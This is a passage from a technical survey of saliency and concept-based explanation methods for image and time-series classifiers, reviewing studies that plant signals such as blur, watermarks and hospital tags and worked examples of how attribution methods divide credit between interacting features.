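The study by Colin and colleagues, in which heatmaps helped people with huskies and wolves but not with two kinds of fox, also compares attribution methods, with about 30 people per method on each task. A method's utility is people's accuracy with its maps divided by their accuracy without them, averaged over the three rounds, so a utility of 1 means that the maps made no difference. Grad-CAM had the highest utility for huskies and wolves, 1.34, and the gradient had one of the lowest, 1.06. On leaves, the gradient and SmoothGrad tied for the highest utility, 1.13, while Grad-CAM's 1.10 was not significantly better than having no maps. A possible reason is that the leaf families differ in thin structures such as veins and margins, which a coarse map blurs together. These structures have distinct locations, so a sharp map that shows where they are does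 much to identify the feature.

For the foxes, utilities ranged from 0.90 to 1.00. To check whether unfaithful maps explained these results, Colin and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked pixels and measured the drop in the model's score. Methods that did well on this test were no more useful to people, and perhaps slightly less. Colin and colleagues favour the hypothesis that people lacked the "what". Their evidence is a metric that approximates human judgements of similarity, on which the highlighted fox regions scored high for every method.

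This result is consistent with the experiments that used planted differences, but it doesn't prove the hypothesis. No group was told which property the classifier used, so we can't tell whether people would have done better with that explanation. Nobody planted the difference between the foxes, so there is no ground truth to check the maps against, and they may also have highlighted the wrong places. The deletion test is only weak evidence that they highlighted the right ones, because images with holes are unlike the training data. The participants were laypeople who each saw only fifteen example images, and a zoologist might have inferred more from a highlighted ear.

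Colin and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which participants had to identify which attributes biased a classifier, on a synthetic dataset where the experimenters knew the answer. Neither concept-based explanations nor counterfactual images, which show how the input would have to change to alter the classifier's output, made people more accurate than no explanation. This is a reason to expect less from these alternatives to saliency maps.

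### Changing one property at a time

A counterfactual image for the red cube would show the same scene with a blue cube, next to the new class score. StylEx, the system from *Explaining in Style*, automates this using the internal controls of its image generator. To find the controls that matter for a class, it starts with images that the classifier assigns to other classes. It moves each control up and down in every image and records the average change in the class's score. It keeps the control with the largest effect, sets aside the images that this control already explains, and repeats the search on the rest.

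In one test of the system, people saw animations of the changes and had to recognise which ones came from the same control. They were right in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the classifier. In another, they described the changes in their own words, and everyone used the word "glasses" for the strongest control of a classifier that judges how old a face looks.

The second test measured how often changing at most ten attributes could flip the classifier's decision, using 1,000 images per classifier. The decision flipped for all the retinal scans and 91% of the images of healthy and sick leaves, but for only 25% of the images of cats and dogs. Flipping 94% of the cat and dog images took 40 attributes. When the generator was trained without the classifier, the figure for retinal scans fell from 100% to zero, because the generator then produced only healthy retinas.

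If an edit to the image flips the decision, that is good evidence that the classifier relies on something the edit changed. It supports a specific claim such as "the classifier relies on eye shape" only if the control changes nothing but eye shape. When two properties always occur together in the generator's training images, one control may change both. If the generator were trained on the CLEVR-Hans images of class 1, for instance, every large cube in its training images would be grey. StylEx was tested on classifiers whose true reliance nobody knew, so the tests don't show how often it would miss a property or combine two in one control.

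### Separating concepts inside the network

Concept relevance propagation looks for the property in the network's own channels. The underlying method passes relevance back from each neuron j to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j, zᵢⱼ is the activation of input i times its weight, and zⱼ is the sum of these products over all inputs. Suppose one channel responds to red surfaces and another to square corners, and both have an activation of 1 on the cube. If the class score is 3 × red + 1 × corners, the channels receive relevance of 3 and 1, and the ordinary map puts the total of 4 on the cube. A model with the score 1 × red + 3 × corners also puts 4 on the cube. Concept relevance propagation follows one channel at a time and gives 3 and 1 for the first model and 1 and 3 for the second.

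Achtibat and colleagues found a comparable case in a trained network. Several channels responded to the buttons in a picture of a remote control. Two that represent round buttons received positive relevance for "remote control", while one that represents the layout of a computer keyboard received negative relevance. The signs were nearly reversed for pictures of laptops. The separate maps therefore showed that channels responding to the same objects differed in the shapes they represent.

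In the cube example, each channel stands for one property. If a single channel responds only to red cubes, splitting the explanation by channel cannot separate the colour from the shape. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that several channels may encode a concept together. One channel may also serve several concepts. In a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they found a channel that responded to the thin white lettering of watermarks and helped the network recognise several classes, including safes and can openers. The same channel also helped it detect pumas' whiskers and spiders' webs, so removing the channel to stop the network relying on watermarks could damage other predictions.

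Example images help people identify what a channel represents only if they vary in everything except the concept. If every example shows a grey cube, a reader can't tell whether the channel represents grey or cubes, so the explanation confuses colour with shape just as the training data did.

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether people could use their method's explanations to detect a planted signal. They trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the image. Each group of 25 people saw explanations from one method and judged whether the border had influenced the prediction.

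| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People who saw Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing, yet they reported the highest confidence, about 77%. Concept relevance propagation received the lowest marks for clarity, so neither confidence nor perceived clarity reliably shows whether an explanation works. The result supports concept relevance propagation, but the artefact was a border, which a correct saliency map could have located, and the participants knew in advance to look for it. The experiment doesn't test whether people could discover that a classifier relied on the colour of an object they expected it to use.

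Concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, start from a property that the user names. To test for grey, the user collects images with and without grey objects and records the activations of one layer of the network for each image. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets, and the direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing to the grey side, is the vector v for "grey". The network's sensitivity to grey on an image is the slope of the class score in that direction:

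sensitivity = ∇S · v

Here ∇S is the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations. In a layer with two neurons, a gradient of (2, −1) and a vector of (0.8, 0.6) give 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1. A positive value means that moving the layer's activations slightly towards grey raises the class score, regardless of which pixels are involved.

This expresses reliance on colour directly, but the user has to think of testing for grey first, and the example images have to show grey on many shapes. If all the grey examples are cubes, the vector may point towards cubes. Achtibat and colleagues object that methods of this type need labelled data and can't be used for exploration as saliency maps can. A small change in the activations also may not correspond to any real change to a picture, so repainting the cube remains the more direct test.

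### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*ConEx* (2026) is designed to remove the need for users to supply concepts. It draws them from models trained on images and text, locates them by segmenting the image, and uses concept activation vectors to build a saliency map. Its evaluation covers several architectures, including vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another. The paper reports better faithfulness scores than existing saliency and concept methods, and includes tests with people. However, its scores for concept quality come from ImageNet photographs, where nobody knows for certain which properties a classifier relies on. Segmentation also works better for a part, such as a beak, than for the beak's colour, because both cover the same segment.

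*MorphoSHAP* (2026) assigns credit to shapes instead of pixels. It extracts structures from the image and labels each with a scale and a geometric type, so an explanation might attribute a prediction mainly to a large elongated structure. This could separate the cube's outline from its size. The labels do not include hue, so a reader would still not know whether the structure's colour mattered. Like the table of Stammer and colleagues, the explanation can include only the properties that its designers chose to list.

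Evaluation has a similar difficulty. *CE-FAM* (2025) assigns contributions to named concepts and judges those contributions by inspecting examples, arguing that no ground truth is available. In one example, a network mistook an indigo bunting for a goldfinch. The highest-ranked concepts may sound plausible for this mistake, but they could equally be the ones a person would expect rather than the ones the network used.

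Synthetic images can provide the missing ground truth if that ground truth records more than location. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Each shape has a random colour, size, rotation and position, and the ground truth is a map of where the shape is. Because the colours are random, they don't help a classifier, which makes the test of location cleaner. But a saliency map gets the same score whether the network distinguishes a filled circle from an empty one by its outline or by the texture inside it.

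*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) comes closer to testing the property itself. It uses 16 abstract concepts, each with its own visual pattern, and six rules that combine them into three classes, so the evaluation can check whether an explanation identifies the right concepts and the right rule. But the patterns sit at separate random positions, so knowing where a pattern is nearly suffices to identify its concept. The evaluation also does not rule out shortcuts through the background. A harder version would put two concepts on the same object, as CLEVR-Hans does with grey and cube, and make only one of them predict the class. It would then check whether the explanation identifies that one.

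## Blur, noise and other signals spread over an image

A network can detect blur in a photograph only by comparing neighbouring pixels, whereas a single pixel of a grey cube is enough to show that the cube is grey. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, and the resulting shade could also occur in a sharp picture.

A row of six grey pixels shows what this does to a saliency map. The sharp row has an edge in the middle: 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Averaging each pixel with its neighbours gives 0, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1. A model could score sharpness by adding up the squared differences between neighbours:

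S = (x₂ − x₁)² + (x₃ − x₂)² + (x₄ − x₃)² + (x₅ − x₄)² + (x₆ − x₅)²

The sharp row scores 1 and the blurred row scores 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3. Blurring changed only the third and fourth pixels, so they are the effective region. But on the blurred row the slope for the third pixel is 2(x₃ − x₂) − 2(x₄ − x₃) = 2/3 − 2/3 = 0, and the slope for the fourth is 0 in the same way. The gradient map therefore gives both pixels 0. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also gives them 0, because both slopes stay at 0 as the row fades to black. It assigns the whole score of 1/3 to the fifth pixel, which blurring did not change. Both maps have an Attr% of 0%, although the model measures only sharpness.

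Another method could mark the third and fourth pixels. This would fix the Attr%, but it would still not show whether the pixels' softness or their brightness mattered.

Noise also can't be judged from a single pixel. A pixel that differs sharply from its neighbours may be noise, or it may be the glint in a bird's eye, so it takes many such pixels to show how noisy the image is. Frequency, the rate at which a pattern repeats, is the clearest example. Take a wave x(t) = cos(2πξt + φ) with frequency ξ and a random starting point φ. The value at any single t has the same probability distribution whatever the frequency, so it carries no information about ξ. Two values a distance d apart do carry some, because their product averages ½cos(2πξd), which depends on ξ.

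### Five signals in photographs of birds

Zhou and colleagues included blur and noise among the signals they planted. They wanted a task that is hard without the signal, so they chose pairs of bird species that a network often confuses and collected 1,200 photographs of each species from Flickr. They randomised the labels, altered the images of one class, and trained a ResNet-34, a convolutional network with 34 layers, from scratch. The alterations imitate accidents of data collection:

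| Signal | Where | What changes | Range of visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | Everything outside a central circle | Gaussian blur | Blur width of 2 to 10 pixels |
| Brightness | A central circle | The image darkens, most at the centre | 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1 |
| Hue | A vertical stripe | Colours shift up and down in a wave | 0.05 to 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1 |
| Noise | A vertical stripe | Some pixels take random colours | 2% to 10% of the stripe's pixels |
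| Watermark | A rectangle | "IMG" and four digits appear somewhere in it | Font size of 7 to 15 pixels |

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 models, each on a random pair of species and a random signal. Of these, 70% exceeded 95% accuracy on the test images, so they must have relied on the signal. None of the five methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently reached an Attr% near 100% on these models.

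SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. On those averages, a pixel inside the region received about 3.3 times as much attribution as one outside it. This is much better than an even map, but 31% of the attribution still fell on pixels unrelated to the label. The results varied so much between signals that the average is a poor guide to any one of them.

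Some of the missing 31% may be legitimate. Because some photographs are soft all over, a network could judge the blur around the edges by comparing it with the sharp centre. The centre would then help the network, even though it doesn't predict the label by itself. Zhou and colleagues argue that pixels outside the region cannot contribute to high accuracy, but this is only certain when those pixels are used alone.

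Zhou and colleagues then varied how visible the signals were. They trained 20 models per signal in groups of five. Within a group, the signal and its region stayed the same while its visibility rose in five steps through the range in the table. A good map should not depend on visibility, as long as the model relies on the signal throughout. The only consistent trend was for SHAP on the watermark, where Attr% rose with the font size. An engineer needs the opposite, because the map is most useful for faint watermarks that are hard to spot without it.

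Another experiment made the birds informative again, by raising the probability r of keeping the original label from 0.5 to as much as 1. Shapley values then set a range for the credit that the planted signal should get. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. A classifier with accuracy p can reach p from the planted signal alone, and some accuracy a, which is at most r, from the original image alone. The Shapley value of the signal averages its benefit over the two orders in which the classifier could receive the information:

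v = ½[(p − 0.5) + (p − a)]

The total credit to divide is p − 0.5. For a perfect classifier (p = 1), the signal's share of that total is 1.5 − a, which is at least 1.5 − r. The signal should get all the credit at r = 0.5, at least 70% at r = 0.8 and at least half at r = 1.

Zhou and colleagues trained 120 models for this test, all with over 95% accuracy. SHAP's Attr% for the watermark fell clearly as r rose, and the gradient followed the predicted range on images that contained the watermark. Neither pattern appeared for the other signals, even with SHAP, which approximates Shapley values. The comparison is loose because the predicted range is based on dividing a classifier's accuracy over a whole dataset, while SHAP divides the class score of one image. Still, it again shows a difference between the watermark and the signals that have no outline.

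An experiment with text suggests that a signal can be hard to find just because it is spread out. Zhou and colleagues randomly gave each beer review one of two labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews with one label and to "a" in reviews with the other, so that any single article revealed the label. They then examined the network's attention weights, which set how much each word counts in its summary of the review. Some researchers treat these weights as attributions. The network was over 97% accurate, but the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Blur is even harder to find, since no single pixel of a blurred region reveals it.

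### Hospital tags and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo and colleagues compared local marks with blur on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they tied one class to a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They used the spurious score to identify models that relied on the signal (spurious models) and models that relied on none of the signals (normal models).

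They scored each map using SSIM, a standard index of how alike two images look, to compare it with a ground-truth map that highlights only the planted signal. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high.

| Method | Hands: tag | Hands: blur | Knees: tag | Knees: blur | Dogs: tag | Dogs: blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
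| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.35 |

Every method scored lower on blur than on the tag in every dataset. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, dropped the most, from 0.81 to 0.13 on hands.

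Despite the high scores for the tag, a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a model uses it. Adebayo and colleagues also showed tagged images to models that ignore the tag. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of these models had a similarity of 0.76 to the tag's ground truth, compared with 0.71 for models that relied on the tag. On the hand images, the similarity was 0.56 for models that ignored the tag and 0.65 for models that relied on it. SSIM may also give small signals higher scores, because a tag's ground truth and any sparse map are both blank almost everywhere.

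The size of the gap is also uncertain because the paper's appendix lists other scores, labelled SISM-GT, in which blur does about as well as the tag. For the gradient on hands, blur scores 0.70 and the tag 0.68. If both sets of scores measure similarity to the ground truth, they conflict.

An engineer who doesn't suspect a spurious signal may only have images without it. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the maps of spurious and normal models on clean images. For gradient maps of hand images, the similarity was 0.37 when the spurious model relied on the tag and 0.28 when it relied on blur. These differences may not be a sign of a spurious signal, because two normal networks with different random starting weights could also have different maps. In practice, the engineer has no normal model for comparison and has to notice something odd in a single model's maps.

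Concept-based methods did not solve the problem. Concept activation vectors detected the tag and the stripes when Adebayo and colleagues tested for each signal by name, but they detected blur poorly. The researchers also tried segmentation, which can find concepts that nobody has named, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they examined and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. In the unwarned group, people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave spurious models a median of 3 and normal models a median of 4, while people who saw only the predictions gave both a median of 4. The maps may have made people slightly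 more cautious, but a median of 3 is the middle of the scale, so it doesn't amount to rejecting the spurious models.

In the warned group, people with SmoothGrad maps gave spurious models a median rating of 3, and people with concept scores gave them a median of 2, the only clear rejection in the study. The published medians do not separate blur from the other signals, but Adebayo and colleagues limit this success to visible signals and class blur as non-visible.

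### When the signal covers the whole image

In both studies, the researchers deliberately left part of the image sharp. Zhou and colleagues require every manipulation to be local so that they can calculate Attr%, and Adebayo and colleagues kept their signals in one part of the image to get a ground-truth map. But a scanner with a softer lens blurs the entire X-ray. The effective region is then the whole image, so the two sums in the formula for Attr% are equal and every map scores 100%, even one made of random numbers.

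The test becomes weaker as the region grows. If the region covers a share q of the image, an even map scores q, and a method achieves (Attr% − q) / (100% − q) of the possible improvement over an even map. For SHAP's averages in the bird experiment, this is (69 − 40) / (100 − 40), or 48%. If the region covers 95% of the image, only five percentage points separate an even map from a perfect one, and at 100% the fraction is 0/0, which is undefined.

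Similarity scores have the same problem. If the ground truth is a uniformly bright map, uniformly bright maps get higher SSIM scores. But blur is easiest to detect at edges, and a patch of cloudless sky looks much the same blurred or sharp, so a map that highlighted the softened edges would be more accurate but score lower.

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) propose a test that needs no region. They also criticise the similarity scores of Adebayo and colleagues as hard to interpret. To show this, they made artificial heatmaps for a classifier of simple shapes with a planted stripe. An ideal heatmap, which highlights the stripe only if the model uses it, had a similarity of 1.000 to the ground truth, and a heatmap of pure noise had 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues had measured almost no similarity between two images of random noise, so a score's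 meaning depends heavily on the images compared. Without a baseline for each case, a reader cannot tell whether 0.65 for a tag and 0.21 for blur are good or bad.

The alternative test replaces the human reader with a second classifier. Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 networks that relied on a planted signal and 100 that did not. They then trained the second classifier to tell the two kinds of network apart, using explanations from 70 of each. Its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks is the Explainer Divergence Score. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and suggests that the explanations contain no usable information about the signal.

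The idea comes from information theory. When the two sets of explanations are the same size, the lowest average loss that any such classifier can reach, in bits, is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them. The divergence is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers often don't reach this minimum, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

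They planted a small square, a stripe or Gaussian noise in two collections of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The noise affected every pixel, so this was a test of a fully global signal. For maps from Integrated Gradients, the scores were:

| Signal | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.799 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.831 | 0.996 |
| Noise on every pixel | 0.717 | 0.987 |

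The maps contained information about the models' reliance on noise, though less than about their reliance on the local signals. On 3dshapes, the classifier was right 98.4% of the time even on clean images from classes unrelated to the noise. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that would alert a person.

The result does not show that the maps reveal noise as the reason for a prediction, because training on noisy images may change a network's filters in many ways, and the second classifier can use any of these side effects. The classifier also had explanations from 140 networks, each labelled with the correct answer. An engineer with one suspicious network does not have those examples and could not produce them without already knowing the signal.

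### Prominent features that the model does not use

The tag experiments suggest that maps may highlight whatever stands out in an image. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this directly in *Feature salience* (February 2026). They trained networks on 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs in three versions. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs but only 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half the dogs and half the cats had it. The last version had no watermarks.

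The confounded networks did rely on the watermark. Their AUROC, the probability of ranking a random picture of one class above a random picture of the other, fell from 0.92 on confounded test images to 0.79 on balanced ones. But the maps hardly reflected which version of the data a network had trained on. On watermarked images, the watermarked area received about twice the attribution of the average pixel for both kinds of network. Across the five attribution methods, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variance in this ratio, while the training version explained 2% to 3%. An edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, produced similar pictures.

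Networks that had never seen a watermark gave it even more attribution than the other networks did. This counts against one defence of the maps, which is that a balanced network may also need the watermark, because it has to subtract it to recognise the dog behind it. Clark and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor, meaning that it is unrelated to the label but helps the network use other features.

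Those maps could still be correct about how the networks respond to each image. The AUROC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 on balanced ones, so the watermark did affect their output. But a map that highlights the watermark would mislead an engineer who takes it as evidence that the network learned to use the watermark as a clue, and people often use such maps this way.

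The encoding of brightness also affected the results. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted values, using 1 for black and 0 for white. The pictures contained the same information and the networks performed equally well. But with a gradient-based version of SHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, adding the bright watermark now lowered the attribution of its area. If such a method uses a baseline of zero, it tends to assign more attribution to bright pixels under the usual encoding and less under the inverted one.

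*Feature salience* also includes a planted signal that covers the whole image. The researchers took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and split each into channels for hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, they darkened half the animals and lightened half the vehicles. They measured the share of attribution on the lightness channel rather than scoring a region, which avoids the problem with Attr%.

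The networks relied heavily on lightness, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on test images where lightness no longer predicted the class. Yet for four of the five methods, the lightness channel's share of the saliency depended mainly on how bright the test image was, rising for lightened images and falling for darkened ones in much the same way for every training version. Only Deconvolution, an older method related to the gradient map, behaved roughly as a user would hope. For confounded networks, it assigned lightness a slightly larger share on both darkened and lightened images, and it showed no such difference for the other networks.

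Measuring by channel works for lightness, which can have its own channel, but not for blur, which changes the relations between pixels within every channel. The experiments used one common type of convolutional network and each method's default settings, so other combinations of network and settings may do better.

If maps do favour prominent structures, reliance on blur should be especially hard to detect with them, because blur removes edges and contrast, whereas a watermark adds them. A blurred background would then get less attribution than the sharp object in front of it, even if the model relied only on the blur. This would fit the low scores that Adebayo and colleagues found, although neither study tested this explanation.

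### Attributing to frequencies

Saliency maps for time series, such as heart recordings and machine sensor data, have the same problem. They give each moment one number, which is useful if the model relies on a brief spike, but a steady rhythm doesn't occur at any particular moment.

Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi tested this with simulated series in *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series* (2023). In some series the label depended on a certain stretch of time, and in others on a hidden property such as the dominant frequency or the trend. They applied Integrated Gradients, SHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its value on a baseline. They used these methods on convolutional networks and LSTMs, which read a series step by step, including versions trained to give cleaner saliency maps. The methods failed systematically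 when the label depended on a hidden property. They later extended the tests to a real dataset on machine maintenance with known hidden patterns. They suggest that Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT could be adapted to such properties, which fits the view that part of the problem comes from the choice of features rather than the methods.

Saliency methods can be adapted to attribute the prediction to frequencies instead of moments in time. The Fourier transform rewrites a series x as a list z of the strengths and positions of its component waves, and the inverse transform turns z back into x. Adding an inverse-transform layer in front of the network lets it take z as input without changing its predictions. Any gradient-based method can then assign importance to each frequency.

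A small example shows the difference. Eight measurements of a wave that completes one cycle have the values x_t = cos(2πt/8) for t = 0 to 7. A model scores the strength of this frequency:

S = (Σ x_t cos(2πt/8))² + (Σ x_t sin(2πt/8))²

The first sum is 4 and the second is 0, so S = 16. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients assigns the eight moments attributions of 4, 2, 0, 2, 4, 2, 0 and 2. These add up to 16, as completeness requires, but they make it look as if the peaks and troughs mattered and the moments midway between them did not. When the attribution is computed over frequencies instead, all 16 goes to the wave with one cycle, which is what the model measures.

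*Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) applied layer-wise relevance propagation, extended through an inverse Fourier layer, to a trained classifier and time series with planted frequencies. Relevance was spread fairly evenly over time but was clearly concentrated on the planted frequencies when the explanation was expressed in terms of frequency. The paper argues that only the frequency explanation makes the classifier's strategy understandable.

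Deletion tests, which removed or added the most relevant features, ranked the maps over frequency first, then those over time, then those over a combined time-frequency representation. But the combined maps had distinct peaks, unlike the maps over time, so a reader would probably have ranked them second.

*Time series saliency maps* (2025) tests Integrated Gradients over frequencies in a case where the correct answer can be calculated from the network's weights. A convolutional filter's weights determine how much it amplifies each frequency, which is called its frequency response. The paper feeds waves of different frequencies into a model with two convolutional filters and compares the attributions with each filter's response. This check needs no planted signal, but it only works for parts of a network that are simple enough to analyse. The paper also shows that, for the Fourier transform,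 its method is equivalent to adding a virtual inspection layer to Integrated Gradients.

Later methods are designed to work without access to the network's internals or to produce simpler explanations. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) reviews two of them. FreqRISE hides random sets of frequencies and measures how the output changes, but it needs many samples and its maps are often noisy. FLEXtime avoids both problems by learning which frequency bands to keep. But it assumes the signal's properties stay the same over time, so it shows which bands matter but not when.

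The same approach could apply to images, where blur is simple to describe in terms of frequency. A Gaussian blur with a width of σ pixels multiplies the strength of a pattern with f cycles per pixel by exp(−2π²σ²f²). With σ = 2, a fine pattern that repeats every 4 pixels keeps less than 1% of its strength, and a broad one that repeats every 50 pixels keeps 97%. An explanation that assigned importance to the fine frequencies would indicate blur much more directly than a highlighted background would. It would not show where the blur was unless the method analysed small windows of the image separately.

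With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients would usually give very little attribution to the high frequencies whose weakness reveals blur. The method multiplies each slope by the distance from the baseline, which is almost zero for these frequencies in a blurred image. A sharp version of the same image would be a better baseline, but an engineer would only choose it if they already suspected blur.

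## How attribution methods divide credit between interacting features

The sharpness score for a row of grey pixels added up the squared differences between neighbours. One of these, (x₂ − x₁)², expands to x₁² + x₂² − 2x₁x₂. Because of the term −2x₁x₂, making pixel 1 slightly brighter lowers the score if pixel 2 is brighter than pixel 1, and raises it if pixel 2 is darker. The two pixels interact, because the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Visible marks can interact in the same way, and a saliency map must then divide credit between them for an effect that neither has alone.

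### What counts as an interaction

Two features do not interact if the model's output is a sum of two parts, one that ignores the first feature and one that ignores the second:

f(x) = g(x without x₁) + h(x without x₂)

Two features interact if the output cannot be written as a sum of two parts that each leave out a different one of them. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) extends this to larger groups: k features interact if the output cannot be written as a sum of k parts that each leave out a different member of the group. One of the paper's examples is ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0, a common operation in image networks. When x₁ = 0, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the output. When x₁ = −1, the same change adds nothing. Both features also affect the plain sum x₁ + x₂, but they don't interact there, because raising x₂ by 1 adds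 1 whatever the value of x₁.

Interaction also differs from correlation, which is a property of the data rather than the model. *Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) gives the example f = x₁ + x₃, with a third feature x₂ that always equals x₃. The model ignores x₂, so x₂ interacts with no other feature, even though it correlates perfectly with x₃. With a fixed baseline, x₂ gets a Shapley value of 0. Some methods instead fill in missing features with values that usually accompany the known ones, so x₂ counts as evidence about x₃. If every feature is 1 half the time, x₁ is independent of the others and the input is (1,1,1), these methods give ½ to x₁ and ¼ each to x₂ and x₃. Dropping x₂ from the list of features that receive credit raises x₃'s value to ½, although the model has not changed.

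Whether features interact can also depend on which output one explains. Suppose a class score is −4 + 3x₁ + 3x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are each 1 if a particular mark is present and 0 if it is absent. The score is additive, so the marks do not interact in it. The logistic function converts the score to a probability of 2% with neither mark, 27% with one and 88% with both. The marks interact in the probability because the second adds far more than the first.

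### Four rules behind one map

Consider again the X-rays that may carry a timestamp and a logo, and suppose the classifier uses only these two marks. Let x₁ be 1 if the timestamp is present and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be the same for the logo. The baseline is an image with neither mark, (0,0). The class score might follow any of four rules: AND (1 only if both marks are present), OR (1 if at least one is), the average (x₁ + x₂)/2, or XOR (1 if exactly one is).

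Two features can be switched on in only two orders, so the timestamp's Shapley value at (1,1) is

½[f(1,0) − f(0,0)] + ½[f(1,1) − f(0,1)]

At (1,1), the timestamp's Shapley value is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½ for AND, ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ for OR, ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½ for the average, and ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0 for XOR. The logo gets the same value by symmetry. At (1,0), the logo has its baseline value and gets 0, so the timestamp gets f(1,0) − f(0,0).

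| Rule | f(0,0) | f(1,0) | f(0,1) | f(1,1) | Shapley values at (1,1) | Shapley values at (1,0) | Pairwise interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (½, ½) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (½, ½) | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Average | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | (½, ½) | (½, 0) | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | −2 |

An X-ray with both marks has the same attribution map whether the model combines them by AND, OR or averaging, but the repair needed depends on the rule. Painting out the timestamp lowers the score from 1 to 0 under AND and to ½ under averaging, but doesn't change it under OR. Under XOR, an X-ray with both marks has a blank map, like that of a clean image, even though removing just one mark would raise the score from 0 to 1.

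A few maps together are enough to identify the rule. The map at (1,0) is different for AND, OR and the average. It is the same for OR and XOR, but their maps at (1,1) differ. The map at (1,0) requires an image with only one mark. If the marks always appear together in the data, no such image exists, and AND, OR and the average all fit the training labels equally well, so accuracy doesn't show which one the network learned. An engineer would have to erase a mark to make the missing image, and its class score would then show which of the three the network learned, without a map.

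The last column of the table is the pairwise interaction:

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

The pairwise interaction measures how much the effect of the timestamp changes when the logo is present. Any function of two binary features has the form f = c + ax₁ + bx₂ + dx₁x₂, where d is the pairwise interaction. The Shapley values at (1,1) are a + d/2 and b + d/2, so each feature gets half of the interaction. A map that shows only these two values doesn't determine d, because any value of d fits the map for some choice of a and b. If the map also reports d, a reader can work out a and b.

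This limit comes from the map's format, since two numbers cannot in general determine three. Changing the method only changes which models share a map. For example, a method could give each mark the drop in score when only that mark is erased, which is a + d for the timestamp and b + d for the logo. At (1,1), the map is (1, 1) for AND, (0, 0) for OR, (½, ½) for the average and (−1, −1) for XOR. This method distinguishes all four rules, but it gives OR the same map as a model that ignores both marks.

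### Reporting the interaction as a separate number

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, obtain interactions by applying Integrated Gradients twice. The attribution of feature i is itself a function of the input, so Integrated Gradients can measure how much feature j contributed to it. For two different features, the result is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

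Integrated Hessians is named after the Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives. The main effect Γᵢᵢ is feature i's ordinary attribution minus its interactions with all other features. All the entries of Γ sum to f(x) − f(x′), so a form of completeness holds.

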